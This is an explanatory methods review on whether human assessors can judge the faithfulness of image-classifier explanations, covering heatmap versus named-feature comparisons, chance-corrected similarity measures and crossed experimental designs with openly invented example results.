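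The predictions and explanations in this experiment were invented, so none of the explanations was faithful. The seven-percentage-point gap between the sensible and the senseless explanation is therefore due only to plausibility. The gap is small compared with the effect of the prediction, which fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that people look at the labels first.

People need intuition to judge an explanation, but it also biases their judgement. Taking it away doesn't solve the problem. When Ford and Keane replaced familiar digits with Kannada ones, people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The bias is probably worst with images, because people recognise a dog or a digit instantly and find it hard to imagine that a network might have labelled the picture without using it. Someone looking at a table of blood measurements is less likely to have a strong view about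 which number the model used.

### When false explanations do put people off

In some experiments, bad explanations did lower people's trust or performance. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, with faithful explanations, random ones or none. The researchers recorded how often people changed their own labels after seeing the classifier's. People trusted the 76% classifier most when it came with faithful explanations and least when it came with random ones. Explanations made no difference with the 3% classifier, because people had already stopped trusting it. With the 97% classifier, adding either kind of explanation lowered people's reported trust.

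*Beyond Satisfaction* describes an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people given meaningful explanations of an image classifier differed significantly in confidence from people given meaningless ones. People's predictions also got worse as heatmaps on line graphs became less correct, over at least part of the range. In a small pilot by Tomczyk and colleagues, people predicted a classifier best from explanations that were faithful by construction, though differences between the classifiers may account for this. Those explanations also predicted the effect of removing a part of the bird, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

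These results are compatible with the less favourable ones. In the experiments on trust and confidence, the bad explanations were random or meaningless, and people can often see that an explanation is nonsense. In the prediction tasks, people had to use the explanations, so a false one could cause mistakes even if no one noticed it was false. None of these experiments shows that people can reject an explanation that looks sensible but is wrong.

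An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose an assessor approves of any heatmap that marks the animal in the picture. The classifier relied on the animal for 90% of its correct labels but 40% of its wrong ones, and a random heatmap marks the animal 20% of the time. The assessor would approve of the following shares of heatmaps:

| | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Heatmap that marks what the classifier used** | 90% | 40% |
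| **Random heatmap** | 20% | 20% |
| **Heatmap that always outlines the animal** | 100% | 100% |

This assessor likes the outline best, although the outline does not depend on the classifier. The outline leads the faithful heatmap by 10 percentage points for correct labels and by 60 for wrong labels. The assessor also prefers faithful heatmaps to random ones, so researchers who tested only those two would wrongly conclude that endorsement tracks faithfulness.

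Real assessors are more flexible. When they know that a label is wrong, they may look for an odd cause, and many would accept the snow behind a husky as the cause. That would raise the 40%, but they would also accept odd causes that had no influence, such as a bright tag that the classifier ignored. The assessors in the 2023 survey saw only wrong labels, and those are the cases where expectations about what a network should use are least reliable for judging what it did use.

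## Whether pixel heatmaps and named features complement or contradict each other

An engineer who can't tell whether one explanation is faithful might hope a second technique will help. Zohdinasab and colleagues found many differences between low- and high-level explanations and called them "highly complementary", meaning that each adds something the other misses. For example, Integrated Gradients might mark the closed loop at the top of a misread 5, while the feature map shows that the stroke is unusually thin. A sceptic would answer that explanations that differ can't all give the cause, so some must be wrong.

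The loop and the thin stroke could both have contributed to the error. A named feature might also supply what *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) finds missing from heatmaps, which is what the model detects in the marked area. The engineer could test whether both features contributed by editing the digit. If thickening the stroke corrects the label and opening the loop doesn't, the heatmap pointed to the wrong thing. If either edit alone corrects the label, both explanations were partly right. Zohdinasab and colleagues made no such edits. They base their case for complementarity on how the techniques group failures and which explanations the assessors chose together.

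### Comparing groups of failures

A heatmap scores each of a digit's 784 pixels, while a feature map gives three measurements, so the two can't be compared directly. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared how the two methods group misclassified inputs, using 250 for each task. Of the 250 digits, 11 came from the test set and two test-generation programs made the other 239. The result therefore mostly concerns artificial fives, whereas the survey used real fives.

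For the heatmaps, a clustering algorithm put failures with similar maps in the same group. The researchers did this with the full heatmaps and again after compressing each one to two numbers. For the feature maps, every occupied cell counted as a group. They then measured how mixed the groups from one technique look when each member carries the label of its group under the other technique. If D is a group and p_i is the share of its members that belong to group i of the other set, A, the Gini impurity of D is

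$$GI(D,A) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

It is zero when all the members of D share a label. Gini Similarity subtracts the average impurity of the groups in a set B from 1:

$$GS(B,A) = 1 - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j} GI(B_j,A)$$

The paper's worked example has three groups in A and four in B. Eight numbered inputs, arranged as follows, reproduce its figures.

| | Groups | Impurity of each group | Gini Similarity |
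|---|---|---|---|
| **A, labelled by B** | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7, 8} | 4/9, 1/2, 4/9 | 0.53 |
| **B, labelled by A** | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6, 7}, {8} | 0, 1/2, 4/9, 0 | 0.76 |

Zohdinasab and colleagues report the larger of the two values, here 0.76, so that small groups nested inside large ones count as a good match.

Across both tasks, the feature maps had an average similarity of 0.65 with Integrated Gradients and 0.64 with LIME, which the researchers consider relatively low. For digits, similarity was lowest (0.39) between a map of boldness and gaps and the compressed LIME heatmaps, and highest (0.94) between a map of rotation alone and the full Integrated Gradients heatmaps.

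### How much similarity chance would produce

Group {8} in the example has an impurity of zero only because it has one member. More generally, random groups also get a score above zero, and the measure does not correct for this. Suppose someone deals the digits into groups of n without looking at them, and that the feature-map cells hold shares q of all the digits. Draw a member of a group, put it back and draw again. The second draw is the same digit with probability 1/n, and otherwise it is a different digit that shares the first one's cell with a probability of about Σq². The expected purity, which is 1 minus the impurity, is therefore

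$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sum q^2$$

The full Integrated Gradients heatmaps formed 44 groups, or about six digits per group. If five cells are equally full, Σq² is 0.2 and chance gives a similarity of 0.33. If one cell holds 90% of the digits and the other four share the rest equally, chance gives 0.84. The paper does not report how many digits each cell held, so these shares are hypothetical, but the published values for digits suggest that the digits were spread very unevenly across the rotation cells.

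| Single feature | Integrated Gradients, full | Integrated Gradients, compressed | LIME, full | LIME, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rotation** | 0.94 | 0.82 and 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.82 and 0.83 |
| **Gaps** | 0.83 | 0.49 and 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.50 and 0.54 |
| **Boldness** | 0.78 | 0.47 and 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.45 and 0.50 |

The compressed columns have two values because the researchers compressed the heatmaps in two ways. Rotation always scores highest, whichever technique produced the heatmaps, as one would expect if most of the digits fell into a single rotation cell. The compressed heatmaps formed about 19 groups of 13 digits. If 90% of the digits were in one cell, chance would give these groups a similarity of 0.83, almost exactly what the study found.

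The 0.94 is therefore 0.10 above its chance level of 0.84. Some of this gap may be real agreement, since digits that slant the same way have strokes in the same places and so tend to produce similar heatmaps. But that would show only that both techniques respond to the digit's pose, not that they identify the same cause. The gap could also come from uneven group sizes. If 30 of the 44 groups contained a single digit and the rest were equal in size, chance alone would produce 0.94.

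The highest score may therefore reflect less agreement than the lowest. The map behind the 0.39 score had 17 occupied cells, and if each had held the same number of digits, chance would have produced a score of only about 0.13. Zohdinasab and colleagues published their data, so anyone could estimate the chance score for each map by shuffling the digits among the heatmap groups a few thousand times and recalculating the similarity each time.

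Correcting for chance would lower all the scores, which supports the finding that the techniques group failures differently. But this doesn't show that they are complementary, because a technique that sorted failures at random would also group them differently from the others. The study also didn't compare Integrated Gradients with LIME. If these two heatmap techniques differ from each other as much as they differ from the feature map, the contrast between low-level and high-level explanations accounts for little of the difference.

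### What the assessors chose together

Zohdinasab and colleagues also point out that assessors often chose a heatmap or the feature map but not both. Their published counts for digits are enough to reconstruct the overlaps. Of the answers that endorsed anything, 139 endorsed exactly one technique, 37 endorsed two and 3 endorsed all three. (With the 108 rejections, this makes 287 answers. The paper doesn't account for the other three.)

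A small overlap is informative only if it is smaller than independent choices would produce. If assessors chose two techniques independently, the expected number choosing both on a question would be the product of the two techniques' totals divided by 29, the number of assessors. The table sums these expected numbers over the ten questions.

| Pair | Chosen together | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
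| **Feature map and Integrated Gradients** | 24 | 19 |
| **Feature map and LIME** | 14 | 16 |
| **Integrated Gradients and LIME** | 8 | 16 |

Assessors combined the feature map with a heatmap about as often as expected by chance, but combined the two heatmaps less often than that. The tendency to choose one explanation and not another was therefore strongest between two techniques of the same kind. This fits poorly with the claim that low- and high-level explanations complement each other because they work at different levels.

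The sceptic has a better case against the two heatmaps, because both are supposed to mark the pixels that influenced the output. If they mark different strokes, an assessor who believes one has a reason to reject the other. But both heatmaps might have marked the same stroke, and the assessor might have chosen the clearer one.

An assessor's choice of both explanations is just as hard to interpret. The question asked for "a possible explanation", so an assessor who selected the loop and the thin stroke may have thought that both contributed, or that either might have been the cause. Others may have been lenient. For the film reviews, the explanations sometimes overlap. In the review that contained "stupid", the word is itself negative, so it and a count of negative words are hardly rival causes.

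Adding a technique will also nearly always reduce the number of answers that reject every explanation, whether or not the technique is any good. If assessors endorsed a meaningless fourth explanation 20% of the time regardless of the digit, it would cover about 22 of the 108 answers that rejected everything, and by the study's reasoning it would look complementary too.

### Where the names come from

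People chose the features on the digit map without input from the network. According to Zohdinasab's thesis, the three researchers who labelled the digits used a web application that listed the feature names already in use so that they could reuse them. They added rotation, which was not among the features from the pilot, at the meeting where they settled their disagreements.

This procedure favours features that people notice, name and agree on, which may give the feature map an advantage when other people judge it. The researchers dropped smoothness, for example, for reasons unrelated to whether the network used it. A heatmap technique does not select for what people recognise, and may mark pixels that mean nothing to anyone. The survey's assessors were also software engineering researchers, like the people who chose the features.

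Any such advantage was too small to put the feature map ahead, since assessors chose it for digits less often than Integrated Gradients. Showing it as three bare numbers probably hurt it, and the choice of images may have too. The researchers found the features by labelling random MNIST digits, nearly all of which a good network reads correctly. They were therefore describing how handwriting varies, and would seldom have noted what makes a 5 look like a 9, such as a closed loop.

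### Features without names

Zohdinasab's thesis also presents DeepTheia, a tool that finds features automatically. It passes each image through a network, either the one under test or VGG-16, and records the activity in a late layer. It then reduces this activity to the two dimensions along which the images vary most. These dimensions become the axes of a map, with each axis split into 25 divisions.

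On digits, the automatic maps separated failures from correct outputs about as well as the maps with named features. The thesis measures this by the average impurity of the cells, where 0 means that every cell contains only failures or only correct outputs and 0.5 is the worst possible score. The best automatic map scored 0.028, and the best map with named features scored 0.031. The thesis warns that single-image cells, which made up about 40% of the cells in its photograph maps, artificially lower this score. The 2023 comparison contains no similar warning about Gini Similarity.

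So finding where a network fails doesn't require names, but people may need them to understand why it fails. The thesis's crowdworker test covered digits and photographs of pizzas and teddy bears, with 40 people for each. Crowdworkers judged the single-cell group more cohesive in 78% of answers, both for photographs and for digits. The comparison images came from cells far apart on the map, which made the task easier than telling two neighbouring cells apart.

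The thesis reports this result under "Understandability". In the 2026 journal version, *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella report the same percentages under "Cohesiveness", which is a better label. They also acknowledge that the features may be hard to interpret in isolation. Nobody asked the crowdworkers what the images in a cell had in common, so the study can't show whether they would have given the same answer, or any answer.

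When DeepTheia takes its features from the network under test, those features are more closely connected to the network's output than slant is, because the network calculates its output from the layer they come from. But their meaning is unknown. People know what slant means, but not whether the network responds to it.

### Combining names and locations

Newer tools are meant to supply the names automatically. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) argue that heatmaps take too much work, because someone has to inspect many of them and decide what the marked regions have in common. Their method groups test images by their surroundings and has GPT-5 mini describe each group in five words. The method picked out disturbances they had added to photographs of dogs, such as artificial snow or blur. With military vehicles, some groups received overlapping descriptions, so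 an engineer couldn't always tell from the words how the groups differed.

A named feature also needs to be checked against the images the network got right. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) makes this comparison with a grid of named concepts instead of pixels. Each cell shows how often one concept fits a set of images better than another, for example "metallic" better than "ears" for trucks. An engineer can compare the grid for correctly classified trucks with the grid for misclassified ones. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an error attribute by comparison, as one with a much higher error rate among images that have it than among images of the same class that don't.

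That definition could still include a feature that only occurs alongside the cause. *FailureAtlas* (2025) makes a similar criticism of methods that rely on a fixed set of images, which make it hard to isolate the factors behind a failure. *GH-ESD* (2025) combines names with locations by having a language model propose reasons for failure and a vision-language model link them to regions of the image. However, finding a feature in an image doesn't show that the classifier used it.

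Experiments that change the image give better evidence. XMutant, the test generator by Chen and colleagues, uses heatmaps to decide which parts of a digit's outline to move. It produced up to 125% more failures than a generator that moves them at random, so the heatmaps evidently carry some information about where the network is sensitive. But human assessors gave the altered inputs their original labels only about 70% of the time, so in some of the "failures" the digit itself may have changed.

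*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents DETECT, a tool that tests a classifier on generated faces. The face generator has separate controls for named features such as glasses, eyebrows and lighting. DETECT adjusts one control at a time and records how far the classifier's score falls. A vision-language model then judges whether the change was relevant to the task.

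They tested two classifiers that detect glasses, both more than 99% accurate. Of the features that strongly affected the score, 65% were relevant for one classifier and only 41% for the other. The first also responded to eyebrow height and the style of the frames, and the second to the width of the face and the lighting. For comparison, Chen, Weissl and Stocco grouped heatmaps of classifier outputs and found that they repeatedly marked the area around the glasses. The heatmaps did not show whether the classifier relied on the glasses or on something that happened to appear with them.

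In this case, heatmaps and named features can complement each other. A heatmap that marks the eye region could reflect glasses, frames or eyebrows, and changing each in turn shows which of them matter. DETECT applies SmoothGrad, which is usually used for heatmaps, to choose which controls to try, so the same method can assign credit to features as well as to pixels. But the controls are not fully independent. Adding glasses can slightly reshape the eyebrows, and DETECT then attributes the whole effect to the glasses.

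## Study designs that separate understandability from faithfulness

In most experiments with heatmaps, either nobody knew which explanations were faithful, or the faithful ones were also the more plausible. A crossed design separates plausibility from faithfulness by showing people plausible and implausible explanations, with half of each kind faithful and half unfaithful.

Psychologists have long studied logical reasoning this way. González and colleagues give the example that if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. The argument is equally valid with cats in place of birds, but people call the bird version invalid more often because its conclusion clashes with what they know. An experimenter who used only believable arguments couldn't tell whether people were following the logic or agreeing with the conclusion.

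The study of an image classifier that follows is invented, as are its results, but published experiments have tried out most of its parts.

### Planting a cause and confirming it

Wang and Wang argue that nobody can yet decide directly whether an explanation of an ordinary deep network is faithful. They therefore edit the training data so that they know what causes the network's behavior. For example, they could paste patches of snow and wooden fence posts into photographs of wolves and huskies, then train two classifiers to tell the animals apart. In the snow classifier's training photographs, every wolf has snow beside it and no husky does, while posts appear equally often with both animals. In the post classifier's photographs, the roles of snow and posts are reversed.

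A network may not use a feature that researchers made predictive in its training data. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, trained a network to distinguish two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks. They made the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks partly predictive of its kind, then changed one attribute at a time and counted how often the network's answer flipped. Changing the animal's colour flipped 7.1% of the answers, and changing the block shape flipped 3.9%. Changing the background colour, which they had not made predictive, flipped 2.6%. Block shape and background differed more clearly when the direction of the changes was taken into account. Changes in block shape explained 31% of the variation in the network's score, whereas changes in the background explained less than 1%.

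The researchers should therefore check every photograph they intend to use. They start with huskies that both classifiers label correctly, add both snow and a post, and keep a photograph only if the labels come out like this:

| | Snow classifier | Post classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither object** | Husky | Husky |
| **Snow and post** | Wolf | Wolf |
| **Snow removed, post left in** | Husky | Wolf |
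| **Post removed, snow left in** | Wolf | Husky |

Removing the snow corrects the snow classifier's label, but removing the post does not. Removing the post serves as a control, because any edit might change a classifier's output. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* describes a similar control for mammograms. To find out whether a classifier relies on a lesion, the researchers fill the lesion in from the surrounding tissue and record how far the score drops. They then fill in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtract the average drop for those regions from the drop for the lesion.

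The choice of replacement pixels can distort such tests, as it can distort deletion scores. In the husky study, the researchers added the snow themselves, so they can restore the original pixels instead.

### Making the four kinds of heatmap

Each photograph needs only two heatmaps, one that marks the snow and one that marks the post. People associate wolves with snow, so they should find the snow heatmap more plausible. Whether a heatmap is faithful depends on which classifier it supposedly explains.

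| | Plausible: marks the snow | Implausible: marks the post |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Shown for the snow classifier | Shown for the post classifier |
| **Unfaithful** | Shown for the post classifier | Shown for the snow classifier |

The faithful and unfaithful heatmaps of the snow are the same picture, so they cannot differ in colour, size or smoothness. The snow and post heatmaps still have to match, so the researchers can draw both as the same blurred ellipse in the same colours, and paste in patches of snow and posts that cover equal areas at equal distances from the dog.

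How a heatmap looks affects how people judge it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether heatmaps lined up with an object in a photograph. People were more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little, and they favored maps whose values were nearly all either high or low. Their answers also depended on whether the same map appeared as a mask, as contour lines or as a continuous heatmap. In the experiment by Bhusal and colleagues, smoothing raised students' ratings but hardly changed faithfulness scores. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) describes a user study with 43 participants that kept the visible area of each picture equal across methods, so that no method had an advantage from revealing more.

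The post might also be more noticeable than the snow. The mammography researchers measured conspicuousness without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the image from a lightly blurred one and keeping the positive values. This leaves small bright spots that stand out from their surroundings. A similar measure would show whether the snow and the post are about equally noticeable, though it would have to be adapted to detect a dark post on pale ground.

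Plausibility needs measuring too, because the researchers could be wrong about what people expect. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, had participants outline the regions of a photograph that they thought were important for a given label. These drawings owe nothing to the classifier. Yang and colleagues averaged them and compared the result p with a heatmap e by cosine similarity:

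$$\text{sim}(e,p)=\frac{\sum_i e_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

Suppose a separate group outlines what makes a husky look like a wolf, and 80% include the head, 40% the body, 50% the snow and 2% the post. If these four regions are equally large, a heatmap that marks only the snow has a similarity to the outlines of 0.50/1.02, or 0.49, and one that marks only the post has a similarity of 0.02. Yang and colleagues used such similarities, along with people's guesses without an explanation, to predict how others would interpret heatmaps of 89 photographs, 59 of which the network had misclassified. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's responses.

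Hand-drawn heatmaps allow this much control, but a study that uses only them doesn't test any real technique. To evaluate Integrated Gradients, researchers could add its heatmaps as a fifth condition and use the four controlled conditions to estimate how much of its success came from plausibility.

### What an explanation could add

The study as described so far has a serious flaw, because assessors cannot tell which classifier produced the label. For both classifiers, they see the same husky, the same label "wolf" and the same heatmap of the snow. They would endorse the faithful and unfaithful heatmaps equally often, and the researchers might conclude that people are bad at recognising faithfulness, even though nobody could have done better with the information shown.

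Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to catch such problems before recruiting anyone. They describe a task by its possible states, the actions a person can take and the payoff u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. The best average payoff available to a perfect reasoner who has information V is

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s)\mid V=v\right]\right]$$

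The perfect reasoner knows how often each state occurs with each piece of information, and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. In the husky study, the state is the object the classifier relied on, the action is to name the snow or the post, and a correct answer has a payoff of 1. The best possible average is 0.5 without any information, and the photograph, label and heatmap don't raise it, because the crossed design makes each heatmap true exactly half the time.

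Researchers can fix this by showing assessors how the same classifier labelled other photographs. Suppose each assessor also sees eight photographs of huskies with the classifier's labels, some with only snow beside the dog and some with only a post. If the classifier labelled the dogs beside snow as wolves and the others as huskies, a perfect reasoner would know that it relied on snow, and the best possible average would rise to 1. The assessors in the 2023 survey saw no such panel, so they had to rely mostly on their own expectations.

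Guo and colleagues call the gap between the best averages with and without information, here 0.5, the theoretic value of explanation. It is the most an explanation could add by helping people use the information they have. They also subtract the average people reach without an explanation from the best average with information. Suppose that in a pilot without heatmaps, people who see the panel name the right object 60% of the time. A heatmap could then improve their average by at most 0.40. If they were right 98% of the time, a heatmap could add almost nothing, and the researchers should make the panel harder to read.

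Comparing randomly assigned groups with and without the explanation measures its actual benefit. If an additional group that sees only faithful heatmaps is right 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the group without an explanation, the benefit is 10 percentage points. That is a quarter of the 40 points available for improvement, and this fraction is more informative than the 10 points alone.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments in this way. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They did poorly without help, and every type of explanation improved their accuracy. In the other, people judged the sentiment of product reviews, and most of the explanations told them almost nothing useful that they hadn't already worked out. The measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. A pilot without explanations would have given the researchers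 good reason to expect such small effects.

These estimates are difficult for real photographs because every image is different and the calculation can easily overfit. Guo and colleagues group similar inputs to avoid this. The planted study is much simpler because only the objects in the panel and the labels they received matter.

### Endorsement rates and sensitivity

Suppose the assessors see one heatmap at a time and say whether it is a possible explanation for the mistake. They endorse the following shares:

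| | Plausible | Implausible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| **Unfaithful** | 65% | 25% | 45% |
| **Average** | 67.5% | 27.5% | |

Making a heatmap faithful raises endorsement by 5 percentage points, while making it plausible raises endorsement by 40. The effect of faithfulness is the same whether or not the heatmap is plausible, so the two properties don't interact here. For debugging, the 30% endorsement rate for faithful but implausible heatmaps may be the most worrying result, because these assessors would dismiss 70% of the heatmaps that correctly identified a strange cause.

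Signal detection theory provides a standard way to express how well people distinguish faithful heatmaps from unfaithful ones. Endorsing a faithful heatmap is a hit, and endorsing an unfaithful one is a false alarm. The hit rate H is 0.50 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.45. The sensitivity index is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) = z(0.50) - z(0.45) = 0 - (-0.13) \approx 0.13$$

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell the two kinds apart. Under the usual assumptions, someone with a d′ of 0.13 who saw a faithful and an unfaithful heatmap side by side would pick the faithful one about 54% of the time. The same formula applied to plausible and implausible heatmaps gives 1.05.

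Researchers measure leniency separately from sensitivity, using a second index called the criterion c. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports both measures for analysts trained to spot AI-generated pictures, who might have become better at it or merely more suspicious of every picture. Their sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, while their criterion showed only a small, non-significant shift, so the training had improved their discrimination.

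An average can also hide a few people who are good at the task. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, and reported a d′ for each participant as well as for the whole group. Individual rates are often 0 or 1, which would make z infinite, so the researchers added 0.5 to each count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. With this correction, an assessor who endorsed none of six unfaithful heatmaps would get a false-alarm rate of 0.5/7, or about 0.07.

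A survey without deliberately false explanations has no false-alarm rate, so d′ cannot be calculated from it. Assessors in the 2023 survey chose Integrated Gradients in 30% of their answers about digits. Even if all those heatmaps were faithful, the assessors' d′ could be 1.12 if they would have chosen 5% of false heatmaps, or zero if they would have chosen 30%. Asking more people or showing more digits would make the 30% figure more precise, but wouldn't reveal the false-alarm rate.

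A study can measure both hit and false-alarm rates if it includes features that the model ignores. In a pilot for *Two4Two* (2021), which introduced the abstract animals, 30 people looked at example images sorted by the network's output and judged which features it used. Two planted biases were found by 43% and 47% of participants, and two irrelevant features were wrongly named by 10% and 17%. The average rates give a d′ of about 1. The hit rates alone would have made participants look much less capable than they were.

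### Four questions in order

Endorsement alone doesn't show what an assessor has understood, so the study asks four questions about each photograph.

| Question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|
| Before the panel and heatmap: what do you think caused the mistake? | The assessor's prior expectation |
| With the panel and heatmap: is this a possible explanation for the mistake? | How plausible the assessor finds the heatmap |
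| Which of these eight things caused the mistake? | The assessor's belief about the cause, which the researchers can mark right or wrong |
| If this object were removed, what would the classifier say? | Whether the assessor understands how the classifier's output depends on the object |

Assessors have to write down their initial guess before they see the heatmap, or the heatmap will influence it. The researchers can then compare how often people who had already suspected the snow endorse the snow heatmap with how often the others do. If only the first group endorses it, the heatmap has mostly confirmed existing opinions. But writing down a guess may commit people to it. The researchers can check for this by letting a randomly chosen third of the assessors skip the question. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring expectations in a separate group, but this meant they didn't know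 what each individual had expected.

Asking assessors to name the cause of a failure reveals misunderstandings that would be missed by asking only whether they endorse an explanation. For example, an assessor might endorse the snow heatmap because they believe the snow hides the dog's paws and makes its legs look longer. The eight options should therefore include mistaken causes like this one, as well as "cannot tell". *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) presents a benchmark that tests interpretability tools on planted flaws. One flaw made the network answer "bullfrog" in about 96% of cases when a smiley emoji was pasted onto an image. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), crowdworkers who used the tools' output to pick the trigger from eight options were right 49% of the time on this benchmark, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

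Asking people whether a classifier is ready for use would be a poor way to test whether they noticed its bias. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Someone who rates a biased classifier highly may have missed the bias, or noticed it and not minded.

The last question tests whether the assessor's belief leads to correct predictions. An assessor who names the snow may still expect the label to be "wolf" without it, because the dog's muzzle also looks wolfish. Chen and colleagues, whose theory explains why people need intuitions to judge explanations, class such "what if" questions as tests of how well people understand the model. The researchers remove either the snow or the post at random, so the label changes in half the cases and an assessor who always gives the same answer scores only 50%.

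People often try to be consistent, so an assessor who has just endorsed the snow heatmap may name the snow for that reason alone. Also asking the last question about a new photograph would show whether the belief carries over.

### Analysing the answers

Each assessor judges several photographs, and many assessors judge each photograph. Two answers from the same lenient person tend to agree, so the second adds less information than an answer from someone new. If each person gives m answers and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the variance of an overall percentage grows by a factor called the design effect:

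$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The 2023 survey of digits had 290 answers from 29 people, so m, the number of answers per person, is 10. Zohdinasab and colleagues did not publish individual answers, so we have to assume a value for ρ, the correlation between answers from the same person. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the 290 answers carry as much information as about 104 independent ones. The margin of error around the 37% of answers that rejected every explanation then grows from about 6 percentage points to about 9.

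The same reasoning applies to images, where the loss is greater. The kappa of 0.19 for Integrated Gradients roughly estimates the correlation between two people's answers about the same digit. Each digit had 29 answers, so the design effect is 1 + 28 × 0.19 = 6.3. The 290 answers therefore provide about as much information about misread fives in general as 46 independent answers would. Doubling the number of assessors would raise that only to 49, whereas doubling the number of digits would raise it to 92. These figures are rough because most of the kappa came from a single digit, but ten images are a weak basis for conclusions about other images, no matter how many people look at them.

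The crossed design avoids part of this problem. A lenient assessor endorses more heatmaps in all four conditions, which hardly affects the differences between them. If every photograph also appears in all four conditions, with different assessors seeing each version, an unusually persuasive photograph raises all four endorsement rates too.

A mixed-effects logistic regression takes account of people and photographs together. For assessor i and photograph j, it models the probability of endorsement p as

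$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1F+\beta_2P+\beta_3FP+u_i+v_j$$

F is ½ for a faithful heatmap and −½ for an unfaithful one, and P is coded the same way for plausibility. The terms u and v stand for the assessor's leniency and the photograph's general persuasiveness. The model treats both assessors and photographs as samples from larger populations, so it is possible to generalise to new ones. It should also let the effects of faithfulness and plausibility vary between assessors and between photographs. Otherwise, a large effect in a few photographs could be mistaken for a general one.

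If people and photographs varied very little, the invented rates would give a β₁ of about 0.24 and a β₂ of about 1.71, so faithfulness would multiply the odds of endorsement by about 1.3 and plausibility by about 5.5.

If answers were independent, the researchers would need about 1,560 answers for faithful heatmaps and as many for unfaithful ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. For example, 260 assessors could each judge 12 of 60 photographs. Comparing each assessor's answers for the two kinds of heatmap should reduce the number needed, while variation between photographs in the effect of faithfulness would increase it. A study the size of the 2023 survey could detect the 40-point effect of plausibility but would probably miss a 5-point effect of faithfulness.

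The researchers should publicly register their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data, as Yang and colleagues and Baer and colleagues did. Testing three effects (faithfulness, plausibility and their interaction) on each of four questions gives 12 chances of a false positive. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 46%.

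Registration also makes a negative result easier to interpret. If researchers state in advance that a difference of less than 10 points is too small to matter, they can later test whether the data rule out anything larger. They should also fix the set of photographs in advance, because dropping awkward ones after seeing the answers could create or remove a 5-point difference.

### Cheaper designs

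Few teams will train two flawed classifiers and recruit hundreds of people. Simpler comparisons are also informative, but each leaves something confounded.

| Design | What it can show | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Random heatmaps as a control** | Whether people prefer real heatmaps to meaningless ones | Faithfulness with plausibility, and often with appearance |
| **Heatmaps swapped between models** | Whether people respond to information about the right model | Faithfulness with other differences between the models' heatmaps |
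| **A group without explanations** | Whether having the explanation changes performance | The truth of the explanation with the effect of having any explanation |
| **Several techniques ranked by faithfulness score** | Whether techniques with better scores help people more | Faithfulness with appearance and complexity |

A random heatmap is usually implausible as well as unfaithful. In the invented results, faithful, plausible heatmaps would get 70% and unfaithful, implausible ones 25%. Researchers might attribute the whole 45-point difference to faithfulness, though it accounts for only 5 points. The random control is still useful because it can show that an apparent benefit has little to do with the explanation's content. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, highlighting words with LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting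 random words raised it by 7. The two confidence intervals overlap considerably. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully.

Swapping real heatmaps between two models keeps the style the same, but it works only if the models' heatmaps differ. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from a normal model and one that relied on a planted tag, using hand X-rays without the tag. With Guided Backpropagation, the visual similarity was 0.75, so assessors would hardly notice a swap. With plain gradients, it was 0.37, so a swap would be a fairer test. A better model's heatmaps may also look more sensible, in which case a preference for them would reflect plausibility.

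Including a group that sees no explanations shows whether an explanation helps at all. González and colleagues included one when they tested the reading-comprehension model that looked for the last word of the question. Without highlighted words, people predicted only 16% of the model's answers, compared with 58% and 69% with the two kinds of highlighting. They gave the true answer to the question 48% of the time, so they were evidently relying on their own reading. The highlights helped, but this comparison alone can't show how much of the benefit depended on their accuracy. A group without explanations also can't provide an endorsement rate, because its members see no explanation to endorse.

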